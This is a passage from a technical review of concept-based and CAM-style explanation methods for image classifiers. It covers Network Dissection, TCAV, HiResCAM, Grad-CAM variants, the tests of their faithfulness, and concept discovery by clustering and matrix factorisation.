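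Names are also limited to the concepts labelled in Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel that responds to something missing from Broden will score badly, even if a person would recognise the pattern at once. Later methods widened the vocabulary by training a caption generator on image regions or by naming channels with CLIP.

### Text from the highest and lowest channel weights

Network Dissection does not use class scores, so a channel's name does not indicate whether the channel matters for a particular decision. Grad-CAM's channel weights provide that information. Selvaraju and colleagues interpret $\alpha^c_k$ as the importance of feature map $k$ for class $c$, and in the journal version of their paper they combine these weights with Network Dissection's names to produce text.

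They used a VGG-16 network trained to recognise scenes and named the channels of its last convolutional layer, with a slightly stricter overlap threshold of 0.05. For a given image and class, the program lists the names of the five channels with the highest $\alpha^c_k$ and the five with the lowest. The highest are supposed to be concepts whose presence raises the class score, and the lowest concepts whose absence raises it.

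For a picture of a bookstore, the top names included "book" and "shelf", and the bottom names included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". For a waterfall, the text included "water" and "stratified". The network mislabelled another scene, which contained no rope, as a rope bridge. The important names were "water" and "bridge", which makes the error understandable. For a picture that the network labelled "elevator door", the heatmap covered the door, but the text did not mention a door because the channels that detect doors had fallen below the overlap threshold and had no name.

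The bookstore example shows a weakness in sorting channels by $\alpha$ alone. A channel's contribution to the heatmap is its weight multiplied by its activation. If the picture has no sky and the sky channel is inactive, that channel did not lower the score, however negative its weight. The text then describes what would count against "bookstore" in some other picture. Similarly, a channel with a high positive weight can add a concept to the list even if it did not detect that concept in this image. Sorting by the weighted feature maps would avoid both problems.

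### A linear map between channel weights and attributes

The weights also vary little between images of the same class. In *Choose Your Neuron*, Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018) computed $\alpha$ for 10,000 randomly chosen images, using the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on animal photographs. They ranked the channels by weight for each image and class, then compared the rankings. The average rank correlation was 0.817 within a class and 0.076 between classes.

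The researchers' partial explanation is that a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, so the gradients are constant inside a region. Fewer region boundaries separate images of the same class than images of different classes. In a CAM network, where a single linear layer follows the averages, $\alpha$ is the same for every image. A list of names sorted by $\alpha$ therefore describes the class more than it explains any one image.

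*Choose Your Neuron* puts this stability to use. Its main aim is to recognise classes for which there are no training images, only descriptions. In one collection, each of 200 bird species has values for 312 attributes, such as throat colour. For every training image, the researchers paired the vector $\alpha^c$ with the attribute vector $k_c$ of its class, and they learned a matrix $W$ that predicts one from the other. Training minimises

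$$1 - \frac{(W k_c) \cdot \alpha^c}{\|W k_c\| \, \|\alpha^c\|}$$

which is zero when the predicted and actual vectors point the same way. On classes held out from training, the predicted weights had a rank correlation of only 0.2 to 0.5 with the actual ones.

To add a new class, the program predicts an $\alpha$ vector from the class's attributes. It then adjusts the class's weights in the final layer until the network's actual $\alpha$ vectors match the prediction. The researchers scored the result by the harmonic mean of accuracy on old and new classes, which is high only if both accuracies are. With VGG-16, the method scored 48.1% on animals and 37.0% on birds, compared with 42.6% and 36.0% for the best rivals, even though the researchers had tuned the rivals on the test data. With ResNet-101, it scored below the best rival on both collections. Still, a classifier built from predicted channel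 weights can recognise animals it was never trained on. This is much stronger evidence that $\alpha$ carries information about attributes than good-looking examples would be.

To generate explanations, Selvaraju and colleagues learned a second linear map in the opposite direction, from $\alpha$ to attributes. The highest-scoring attributes become the text. For a yellow-headed blackbird, these included a yellow throat and black wings. The same map also names channels without pixel labels. The program feeds it a vector with a 1 for one channel and 0 for all others, and takes the highest-scoring attribute as that channel's name.

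On the bird images, the text captured 83.9% of the true attributes. This figure measures whether the text is correct about the bird, not whether the network used those attributes. Because $\alpha$ differs so much between classes, it nearly identifies the class, so a mapping trained on class attributes could learn to output the attribute list for each species. The text would then mention a yellow throat even if the network had relied on the beak. In some failure cases, the named channel responded to a generally yellowish area rather than to the body part in its name, which suggests that the channel names are also imprecise.

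### Splitting a class into concepts

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, dropped the requirement that a concept belong to one channel. For each of 660 object and part concepts in Broden, they trained a linear classifier to detect the concept from the activations at one position. The classifier has one weight per channel, and these weights, once centred and rescaled to length 1, form the concept direction $q_i$.

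In a network that CAM can explain, a class also has one weight per channel, so its weight vector $w_c$ lies in the same space as the concept directions. The method writes it as a sum of concepts plus a residual $r$:

$$w_c = s_1 q_1 + s_2 q_2 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

It builds the sum one concept at a time. At each step it tries every remaining concept and keeps the one that leaves the smallest residual, with the condition that all the coefficients $s_i$ stay positive, because negated concepts are harder to understand. Multiplying both sides by the vector $a$ of average activations then splits the class score:

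$$S^c = \sum_i s_i \, q_i^\top a + r^\top a + b_c$$

Suppose a network has two channels, a class has the weights (10, 5), and the direction for "sofa" is (0.6, 0.8). The best coefficient is $10 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.8 = 10$, so the sofa part of the class vector is (6, 8) and the residual is (4, −3). For an image with average activations of 2 and 1, the score is 25. The sofa part contributes 20 of this and the residual 5. For an image with averages of 1 and 2, the score is 20. The sofa part contributes 22 and the residual −2, so a concept's share of the score can exceed 100%.

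The program can also make a heatmap for each concept by applying $s_i q_i$ to the activations at every position before averaging. These heatmaps and the residual's heatmap add up to the CAM heatmap. For networks with fully connected layers, Zhou and colleagues split Grad-CAM's vector $\alpha^c$ for each image instead of splitting $w_c$. The parts then add up to Grad-CAM's weighted sum, so they only approximately show how the score divides.

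For a picture of a topiary garden, the largest shares were 21.0% for "hedge", 7.6% for "palm" and 6.6% for "tail", and the residual was 46.0%. Some explanations raised doubts about how a network had reached a correct answer. VGG-16 recognised a crosswalk partly through the concept "airplane" and a market partly through "sofa". A ResNet-18 gave the same answers but relied on more relevant concepts.

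The residual is often larger than in the garden example. For scene classification with ResNet-50, it averaged 65.9%, so the named concepts left most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Zhou and colleagues note that a bigger vocabulary might not remove the residual, since a network may use features for which people have no concept. Showing the residual is an advantage over a list of five names, which doesn't show how much it leaves out.

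The residual makes the sum exact for any choice of directions, so exactness is no evidence that the names are right. The split is also not unique. If "sofa" and "cushion" have similar directions, the one that the program picks first can be assigned the contribution of both. Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers which of two explanations seemed more reasonable, and on average the workers preferred the new method's explanations to those from CAM, Grad-CAM and Network Dissection. In a second test, workers tried to identify the better of two networks from one pair of explanations, and the method did about as well as Grad-CAM or marginally better. These tests mostly measure plausibility, and they do not show that removing the "hedge" part of an image would lower the score by a fifth.

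### Testing sensitivity to a concept

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) also uses concept directions, but the user defines the concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) take a set of example images, such as striped textures, and a set of random images. They run both through the network and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets' activations in one layer. The concept direction $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. In some cases 30 example images were enough.

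The next step measures how the class score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

$$S_v(x) = \nabla y^c(x) \cdot v$$

Here $\nabla y^c(x)$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to all activations in the layer, the same gradient Grad-CAM starts from. TCAV projects this gradient onto the concept vector $v$, whereas Grad-CAM averages it over positions. If $v$ had the same value $v_k$ at every position of channel $k$, the sensitivity would be $Z \sum_k v_k \alpha^c_k$, a weighted sum of Grad-CAM's channel weights $\alpha^c_k$ with coefficients set by the concept.

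The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which $S_v(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9 for stripes and zebras means that moving towards "striped" would raise the network's zebra score for 90% of zebra images. A barely positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one. The score also describes a whole class and doesn't locate the concept in any image.

Any set of images produces a direction, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and tested whether the scores differed consistently from 0.5. This test filtered out a false result that dots were important for zebras. In two standard networks, the results that passed linked red to fire engines, arms to dumbbells and the concept "female" to aprons.

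Kim and colleagues also built a case in which they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the captions were correct. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how much each one depended on the image. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the image. For cucumbers, reliance on the image grew as the captions became less reliable. The TCAV scores followed both patterns closely. Fifty crowd workers who looked at heatmaps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Those heatmaps came from two pixel-gradient methods, so the experiment did not test Grad-CAM.

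This experiment is the best evidence of faithfulness among the early concept methods, because the researchers changed the input and compared the effect with the explanation. But it covers a simple choice between two sources, and a caption is easier to separate from a photograph than stripes are from a zebra. A medical test was less controlled but closer to practical use. When grading mild cases of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, a network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that indicates a more serious stage. It also often rated mild cases as moderate, and a doctor who saw the results wanted it to give the aneurysms less weight.

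### How the labelled images affect the names

Network Dissection, Interpretable Basis Decomposition and TCAV all depend on a probe dataset, the labelled images that define the concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of changing the probe dataset while keeping the network the same. It used a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with ADE20k and Pascal, two parts of Broden, as the probe datasets.

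Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 channels very different names on the two datasets. The table gives examples, with the overlap score after each name.

| Channel | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant, 0.082 | potted plant, 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus, 0.067 | bus, 0.200 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | tv, 0.086 |

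All ten names pass the usual threshold of 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether channel 239 responds to both pool tables and horses, with each dataset revealing only one of them. But they found that a channel's score for the name from the other dataset was usually below 0.04.

TCAV's concept directions were no more stable. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers learned one direction from each dataset and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.08, although the directions from both datasets detected their concepts well. Evidently, many different directions can separate the same kind of examples in a space with so many dimensions. Kim and colleagues' significance test would not detect this problem, because it varies the random images but not the source of the concept images.

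Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is the different mix of images in each dataset. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend a probe dataset similar to the network's training data, but admit few suitable collections exist. They tested each method on only one network, so the rate of renaming could be lower for other networks.

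Their second objection is that explaining "bathroom" through "toilet" and "shower" assumes the network detects these objects first and infers the room from them. For the bathroom class, all five of the main concepts from Interpretable Basis Decomposition were harder to learn from a network's features than "bathroom" itself. Each of the ten scene classes they examined had at least one such concept. This raises the serious possibility that the concepts are merely correlated with the class, since a direction labelled "shower" may partly detect bathrooms, but it does not prove the explanations wrong.

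Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, reply to the dataset problem with statistics. They treat a channel's score for a name as an estimate from a sample of images and calculate how far it may be from the true value. For intersection over union, counted by image, the margin of error with probability $1 - \delta$ is

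$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of candidate names and $m$ is the number of images in which the channel is active, the concept is present, or both. The true score of the chosen name is then at most $2\varepsilon$ below that of the best name available. With 1,000 names, 500 relevant images for each and 95% confidence, $2\varepsilon$ is about 0.21. Broden has on average 491 images per object label, so a guarantee of this kind would be loose for many names. (Network Dissection counts pixels instead of images, so its threshold of 0.04 is not directly comparable.)

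Yan and colleagues also repeat the naming on resampled versions of the probe dataset and report a set of possible names for each channel, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one. This conveys the uncertainty better than a single label. But the guarantee depends on the images being a random sample of the kind of data the user cares about, which they aren't when someone uses Pascal images to name the channels of a scene classifier. A larger sample from Pascal would make "horse" a more stable name for channel 239, but not a better description of what the channel does on scenes.

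## Whether the heatmap shows what the model used, 2018 to 2026

Naming a channel or image region helps explain a decision only if the network used it to reach that decision. The original paper's evidence on this point was weak, since Grad-CAM's ranking of image patches had a correlation of only 0.254 with the effect of covering them. Starting in 2018, researchers built test cases in which they knew part of the right answer in advance, such as networks with random weights and a network that could not use the bottom of the picture.

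### Random weights and random labels

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that reflects what it learned should change when the weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back towards the image. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original for the same picture. They also randomised single layers and left the others intact.

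For their second test, they shuffled the training labels in collections of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained networks until the networks reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised arbitrary answers and can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network that learned the true labels.

Grad-CAM passed both tests. Its maps changed with the weights, and they became more fragmented when the network was trained on random labels. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were random. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

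How clearly Grad-CAM passed depends on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch. On this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. The formula may partly explain this. Randomising only the layers above the chosen one changes the channel weights but not the feature maps $A^k$, so the new heatmap is a different mixture of the same shapes.

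Passing shows that a map depends on the learned weights. It does not show that the map marks the right places, and a map of pure noise would pass too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved this for SSIM. For two matching patches with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, one factor of the index is

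$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $C_2$ is a constant. Independent noise has a covariance of zero, which pushes the factor close to its minimum. In this test low similarity is the good result, so noisy methods do well for the wrong reason.

Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the network's weights are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above cannot use it, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. In their comparison, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when they randomised the network but better when they covered parts of the image with blurred patches. A method can therefore fail the randomisation test and still predict the effect of changing the image fairly well.

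The test remains common in applied work. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, combine it with deletion and insertion tests to check that their network relies on the signer's hand. *AgroVisNet* (2026), a paper on a crop disease classifier, reports that Grad-CAM's maps became nearly uniform after the researchers randomised the last layers. This rules out a map that only traces the leaf's outline, but the network could still have used parts of the leaf that the map doesn't highlight.

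### One channel weight for every position

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, found a more specific fault. Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight and applies it to the whole feature map, even when the later layers treat one part of that map differently from another. A single 2×2 feature map and its gradient are enough to show the effect:

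$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The class score depends only on the top row of the feature map. Grad-CAM averages the four gradients to get a channel weight of 0.5, and multiplying the feature map by 0.5 gives 2 at the top left and 2 at the bottom right. Both corners look equally important, although the network did not use the bottom right.

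HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by its own gradient and only then adds up the channels:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

In the example, this gives 4 at the top left and 0 at the bottom right. If a single linear layer with no constant term takes the feature map as input, the score is also 4. If the activation at the bottom right then rises from 4 to 40, the score and the HiResCAM map stay the same, but Grad-CAM's values become 2 and 20. After rescaling, the unused bottom-right corner is ten times as bright as the top-left corner that produced the score.

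HiResCAM comes with a guarantee for networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The score is then

$$y^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b_c$$

and the gradient at each position is simply the weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$. HiResCAM's values are the terms of this sum, grouped by position, so they add up to the score minus the constant. Every positive value marks a position that raised the score, and every negative value one that lowered it. The guarantee requires the score before the softmax and the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It does not cover VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, and Draelos and Carin know of no gradient method that offers the same guarantee for every network.

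Many standard networks do not have this problem at their last convolutional layer. If a network averages its feature maps and then applies one linear layer, the gradient for each map is the same at every position, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same heatmap. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among these networks. The choice between the two methods matters for networks like VGG-16, and for anyone who applies Grad-CAM to an earlier layer to get a finer grid.

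To compare the two methods, the researchers had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. They then measured the distance between each map and the positions the network used. For HiResCAM the distance was zero, as its guarantee implies, so the experiment in effect measures how far Grad-CAM departs from HiResCAM. With the ResNet version, Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes.

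Crowd workers compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 pairs of an image and a class, without knowing which method had produced which map. For most classes, they found Grad-CAM's maps bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of the answers said Grad-CAM highlighted the bigger area and 14% said HiResCAM did, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the true outlines of objects, scoring 31.8 against 29.1 on the ResNet version. Grad-CAM's maps thus looked better and scored higher on overlap, even though they departed from the network's computation.

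They also show examples from chest CT scans. For two findings in the lungs, HiResCAM marked the lungs, while Grad-CAM marked the heart and the body wall. A doctor reading the Grad-CAM maps would conclude that the network had relied on the wrong organ.

### A network that cannot see the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, showed the fault by building networks that cannot use part of the picture, so any highlighting in that part is certainly wrong.

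They began with a theorem about a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. Its weights are random, except the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps, which are zero, so the lower half of the image has no effect on the score apart from a narrow strip near the middle. They proved that if the network has more than 20 channels, Grad-CAM's expected value is still positive wherever the image is not completely black.

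The upper half alone determines the channel weights, but Grad-CAM also applies them to the lower half. With random weights, the weighted sum at an unused position is as likely to be positive as negative. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average over many random networks is above zero. The theorem therefore does not prove that every such network has a misleading map, and it does not cover trained networks.

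The researchers took a version of VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights that connect the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to the first fully connected layer, then trained the network on ImageNet. The top five rows also respond to pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, have no effect on the output. The network still gave the right label for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask.

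Each test picture contains one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible zone. The researchers made the STACK-MIX pictures by joining parts of two ImageNet photographs, and the STACK-GEN pictures with an image generator. Each collection has 100 pictures. The table gives the average strength of each map in the invisible zone, where the correct value is 0.

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
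|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of the channel | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted average of the positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active positions more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the image after masking it with the channel | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the score after removing the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Search for weights that keep the masked image's score high | 32.7 | 32.0 |
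| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the activations, with no class score | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at every position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squared values in the invisible zone, divided it by the same quantity for the whole map, and multiplied by 100, so these figures are not percentages of the map's total. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49, since $\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.49$. Grad-CAM's 22.7 is well below that, so most of its highlighting is in the part the network can see. Eigen-CAM does no better than a uniform map.

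Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure each channel's effect by running the network instead of taking gradients, and they still highlight the invisible animal. The fault therefore comes from giving each channel a single weight, however carefully that weight is chosen. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter 2025 paper by the same authors, presents the same theorem and results.

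HiResCAM scores zero because the gradient is exactly zero in the masked rows. But it also leaves the bottom 61% of the image blank, although only the bottom 24% is invisible to the model. Pixels in the strip between can influence the score through activations higher up in the grid, so enlarging the grid to the size of the image shows their evidence in the wrong place. The guarantee applies to positions in the feature maps and is less exact for pixels.

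Researchers have made imperceptible changes to pictures that alter the heatmap but not the predicted label, which is another way heatmaps can be unreliable.

### What the main variants change

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) designed *Grad-CAM++* to handle pictures with several objects of the same class. They noticed that Grad-CAM gives more weight to channels that respond over a large area. In their example, three feature maps of 80 positions each have 15, 4 and 2 active positions. If the gradient is 1 at the active positions and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's channel weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smallest object almost disappears. Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted sum of the gradients instead, which gives all three maps the same weight in this example. In real networks, it computes the sum's coefficients from second and third derivatives of the class score.

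Grad-CAM++ also discards negative gradients. Suppose the gradients in the two-position example were 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, so that they cancel in Grad-CAM's average. Grad-CAM++ would give the channel a positive weight everywhere, so its map would highlight the bottom right as evidence for the class, although it was evidence against the class. HiResCAM would give the two positions 4 and −4.

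Score-CAM measures each channel's effect on the class score instead of using gradients. It enlarges the channel's feature map to the size of the image, scales it to values between 0 and 1 and multiplies the image by it, which leaves only the areas where the channel is active visible. The class score for this masked image determines the channel's weight. This avoids assuming that a gradient describes the effect of large changes, but the network has to run once per channel, or 512 times for the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

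LayerCAM gives each position its own weight, as HiResCAM does, and is designed to produce usable maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids. Finer-CAM takes gradients of the difference between the scores of the chosen class and a similar class, rather than of the chosen class's score alone, so that features common to both tend to cancel. For two related bird species, the map would concentrate on the markings that distinguish them.

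Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, place several of these methods on one scale. They arrange the gradients in a matrix $G$ with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces every number in a column with the column's average, while HiResCAM leaves $G$ as it is. A small change $\Delta A$ in the activations changes the score by approximately the sum of its products with the entries of $G$. If a method uses another matrix $W$ in place of $G$, its error in predicting that change is at most

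$$\|G - W\| \, \|\Delta A\|$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. For HiResCAM, $W = G$ and this error is zero. SVD-Fusion CAM, the researchers' own method, keeps only the few strongest patterns in $G$, each of which combines one spatial layout with one set of channel weights. They prove that even the single strongest pattern has an error bound at least as low as Grad-CAM's.

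The tests used 859 brain scans with tumours, 1,401 photographs of everyday objects, and networks from the EfficientNet family. The table shows how often a map's highest point fell on the target.

| Method | Brain tumours | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.91% | 89.01% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.63% | 88.22% |
| LayerCAM | 30.73% | 84.80% |
| HiResCAM | 25.38% | 91.36% |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers combined | 43.31% | 94.72% |

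LayerCAM does better than Grad-CAM on tumours but worse on everyday objects, so a ranking from one kind of image may not hold for another. The researchers applied LayerCAM to the last layer, which is not its intended use. Its map also hardly changed when they randomised the classifier's weights, so its good result on tumours is less convincing as evidence that the map shows what the classifier used.

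Much of the difference between the two columns comes from the size of the target. Pituitary tumours cover 1.41% of the image on average, less than one cell of the last layer's 8 by 8 grid, and Grad-CAM's highest point fell on them in only 1.3% of cases. No choice of weights can locate a target within a cell. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that a target must cover about four cells for the last layer alone to be enough.

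Their results also show that locating the object is different from following the network. With a single layer, SVD-Fusion CAM concentrated its map on tumours more than HiResCAM did, although it discards part of the gradient that HiResCAM keeps. The strongest pattern in the gradient holds only 30% to 35% of its energy (the sum of its squared values), and the five strongest together hold 63% to 69%.

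### Tests that change the picture

Tests that change the pixels measure more directly what the model used, but recent results do not agree on the best variant. *AgroVisNet* masked pictures of leaves with their heatmaps and measured how much the network's confidence fell. The average drop was 41.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% with Grad-CAM++, so Grad-CAM's maps kept more of what the network relied on. However, this measure tends to favour maps that leave more of the picture visible. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose not to use it because other researchers had found a flaw in it.

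The size of the highlighted area complicates other comparisons as well. *DD-CAM* (2026) searches for a minimal set of units in the last layer that preserves the network's decision. In its tests, Score-CAM did slightly better on a score combining several measures of map quality, but it highlighted much larger regions and needed 2.4 times as much computation. XGrad-CAM produced the simplest maps but did worse on faithfulness. The choice of method could reasonably depend on whether someone wants a small region or wants to be sure of including all the evidence.

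Faithfulness also depends on the network. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied Grad-CAM to 90 saved states of three kinds of network, with accuracies from 10% to 80%. Explanations for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, were more faithful than those for VGG-16. One of its measures, the correlation between heatmap values and changes in the output, showed no consistent trend with accuracy. VGG-16's poor result fits the theory, since ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps and VGG-16 does not. But the networks differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the averaging caused the difference.

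The highest scores on deletion and insertion tests now come from methods that search for the important regions directly. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic procedure, in which a program divides the image into regions, tries each one, keeps the one that raises the class score most, and repeats with the rest. For 64 regions this takes 2,080 trials, whereas Grad-CAM needs a single forward and backward pass. The search methods optimise nearly the same quantity that the tests measure, which partly explains their lead. Their lead still shows that better rankings of the regions exist than the ones gradients produce.

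Gu and colleagues also point out that the best small set of regions does not always include the best single region, because some regions are useful evidence only in combination with others, which no heatmap can show.

*CAMBench-QR* (2025), which tests CAM heatmaps on pictures of QR codes, concludes that no single method is best on all the usual criteria. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) similarly concludes that no weighting rule yet guarantees faithfulness, high resolution, low computation and use with any model at the same time. For networks that end in a single fully connected layer, HiResCAM is still the safer choice for showing which positions contributed to the score, because its result for these networks follows from how the score is calculated and does not depend on a benchmark.

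### Errors that carry over to structured explanations

The errors in a structured explanation depend on what it is computed from. A program that names whatever lies under the bright areas of a finished heatmap repeats every mistake in the map. For a STACK-MIX picture of two dogs, it could report that the network relied on both, although one was invisible to the network. Because "dog" is the correct name for both animals, this mistake is harder to notice than a bright patch on an empty background. The program also could not recover the negative evidence that the ReLU removed.

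Explanations built from the channel weights avoid errors of location but are still affected by the averaging. Suppose the channel in the two-position example responds to water and is active only at the bottom right, with an activation of 4. It contributes nothing to the score, because the network does not use that row. Yet its channel weight is 0.5, and its weighted feature map has a value of 2 there. A text built from either the highest weights or the weighted feature maps could therefore list "water" as a reason for the decision. This error can affect the texts that Selvaraju and colleagues generated for VGG-16 and the concept shares that Zhou and colleagues derived from Grad-CAM's weights.

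The remedy is to multiply each activation by its own gradient before adding over positions:

$$C^c_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} A^k_{ij}$$

This calculation uses the same products as HiResCAM but adds them up for each channel instead of each position. For the water channel, the result is 0. If the network ends in one fully connected layer, the values for all channels add up to the class score minus its constant, so a list of named channels can include each channel's exact contribution. In a network like VGG-16, these contributions are only estimates.

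Methods that look for concepts directly in the activations do not use Grad-CAM's average. Their risk, as Schut describes, is that a network can encode something without using it. The blind network's convolutional layers processed the lower animal in the same way as the upper one, and only the next layer excluded it. Such a method could therefore correctly name and locate a concept such as "fur" in the activations of the invisible zone, even though the concept had no effect on the answer.

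## Concepts found by factoring the activations, 2019 to 2026

Network Dissection, Interpretable Basis Decomposition and TCAV can only find concepts for which someone has already collected images. In 2019, researchers began looking for concepts in the network's own activations instead. They searched for patterns that recur across many images, then worked out what they meant.

### Clusters of image segments

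*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which needs only a trained network and about 50 images of one class. ACE cuts each image into 15, 50 and then 80 segments to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It resizes each segment to fill the network's input and records the activations in a late layer. It then groups segments with similar activations into clusters, removes the outliers from each, and treats each cluster as a concept. Finally, TCAV ranks the concepts by their effect on the class score.

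For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle ranked high and the asphalt low. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, which explains how the network could have learned to rely on them.

They also tested the ranking on 1,000 other images. Removing the five most important concepts made the network mislabel over 80% of the images it had labelled correctly, while keeping only those five recovered roughly 80% of its original accuracy. They then pasted segments of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank picture. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly. It evidently needs the right parts for these classes but not the right arrangement, which a heatmap of an ordinary photograph could not show.

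ACE has some weaknesses. It puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even if the segment shows both fur and stripes, and it discards anything it treats as an outlier. It fills the area around each segment with a constant colour, which can affect the activations. Its explanations describe a class, so they do not show how much each concept contributed to an individual prediction.

### Non-negative matrix factorisation

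Factoring allows a patch to contain several concepts at once. The program runs the network on a set of images, usually from one class, and arranges the activations of one layer in a matrix $A$, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. A hundred images with a 7 by 7 grid and 512 channels give 4,900 rows and 512 columns. The program then looks for two much smaller matrices whose product is close to $A$:

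$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept direction. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept at one position, so a column of $U$, laid out on an image's grid, is a heatmap for one concept. The user chooses the number of concepts, and the program minimises the sum of squared differences between $A$ and $UW^\top$. No entry of $U$ or $W$ can be negative, so concepts can only add to one another. This constraint suits activations that have passed through a ReLU, because they are also non-negative.

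Here is an exact factorisation for one image with a 2×2 grid, three channels and two concepts. The rows of the first matrix are the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right positions.

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 2 & 6 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

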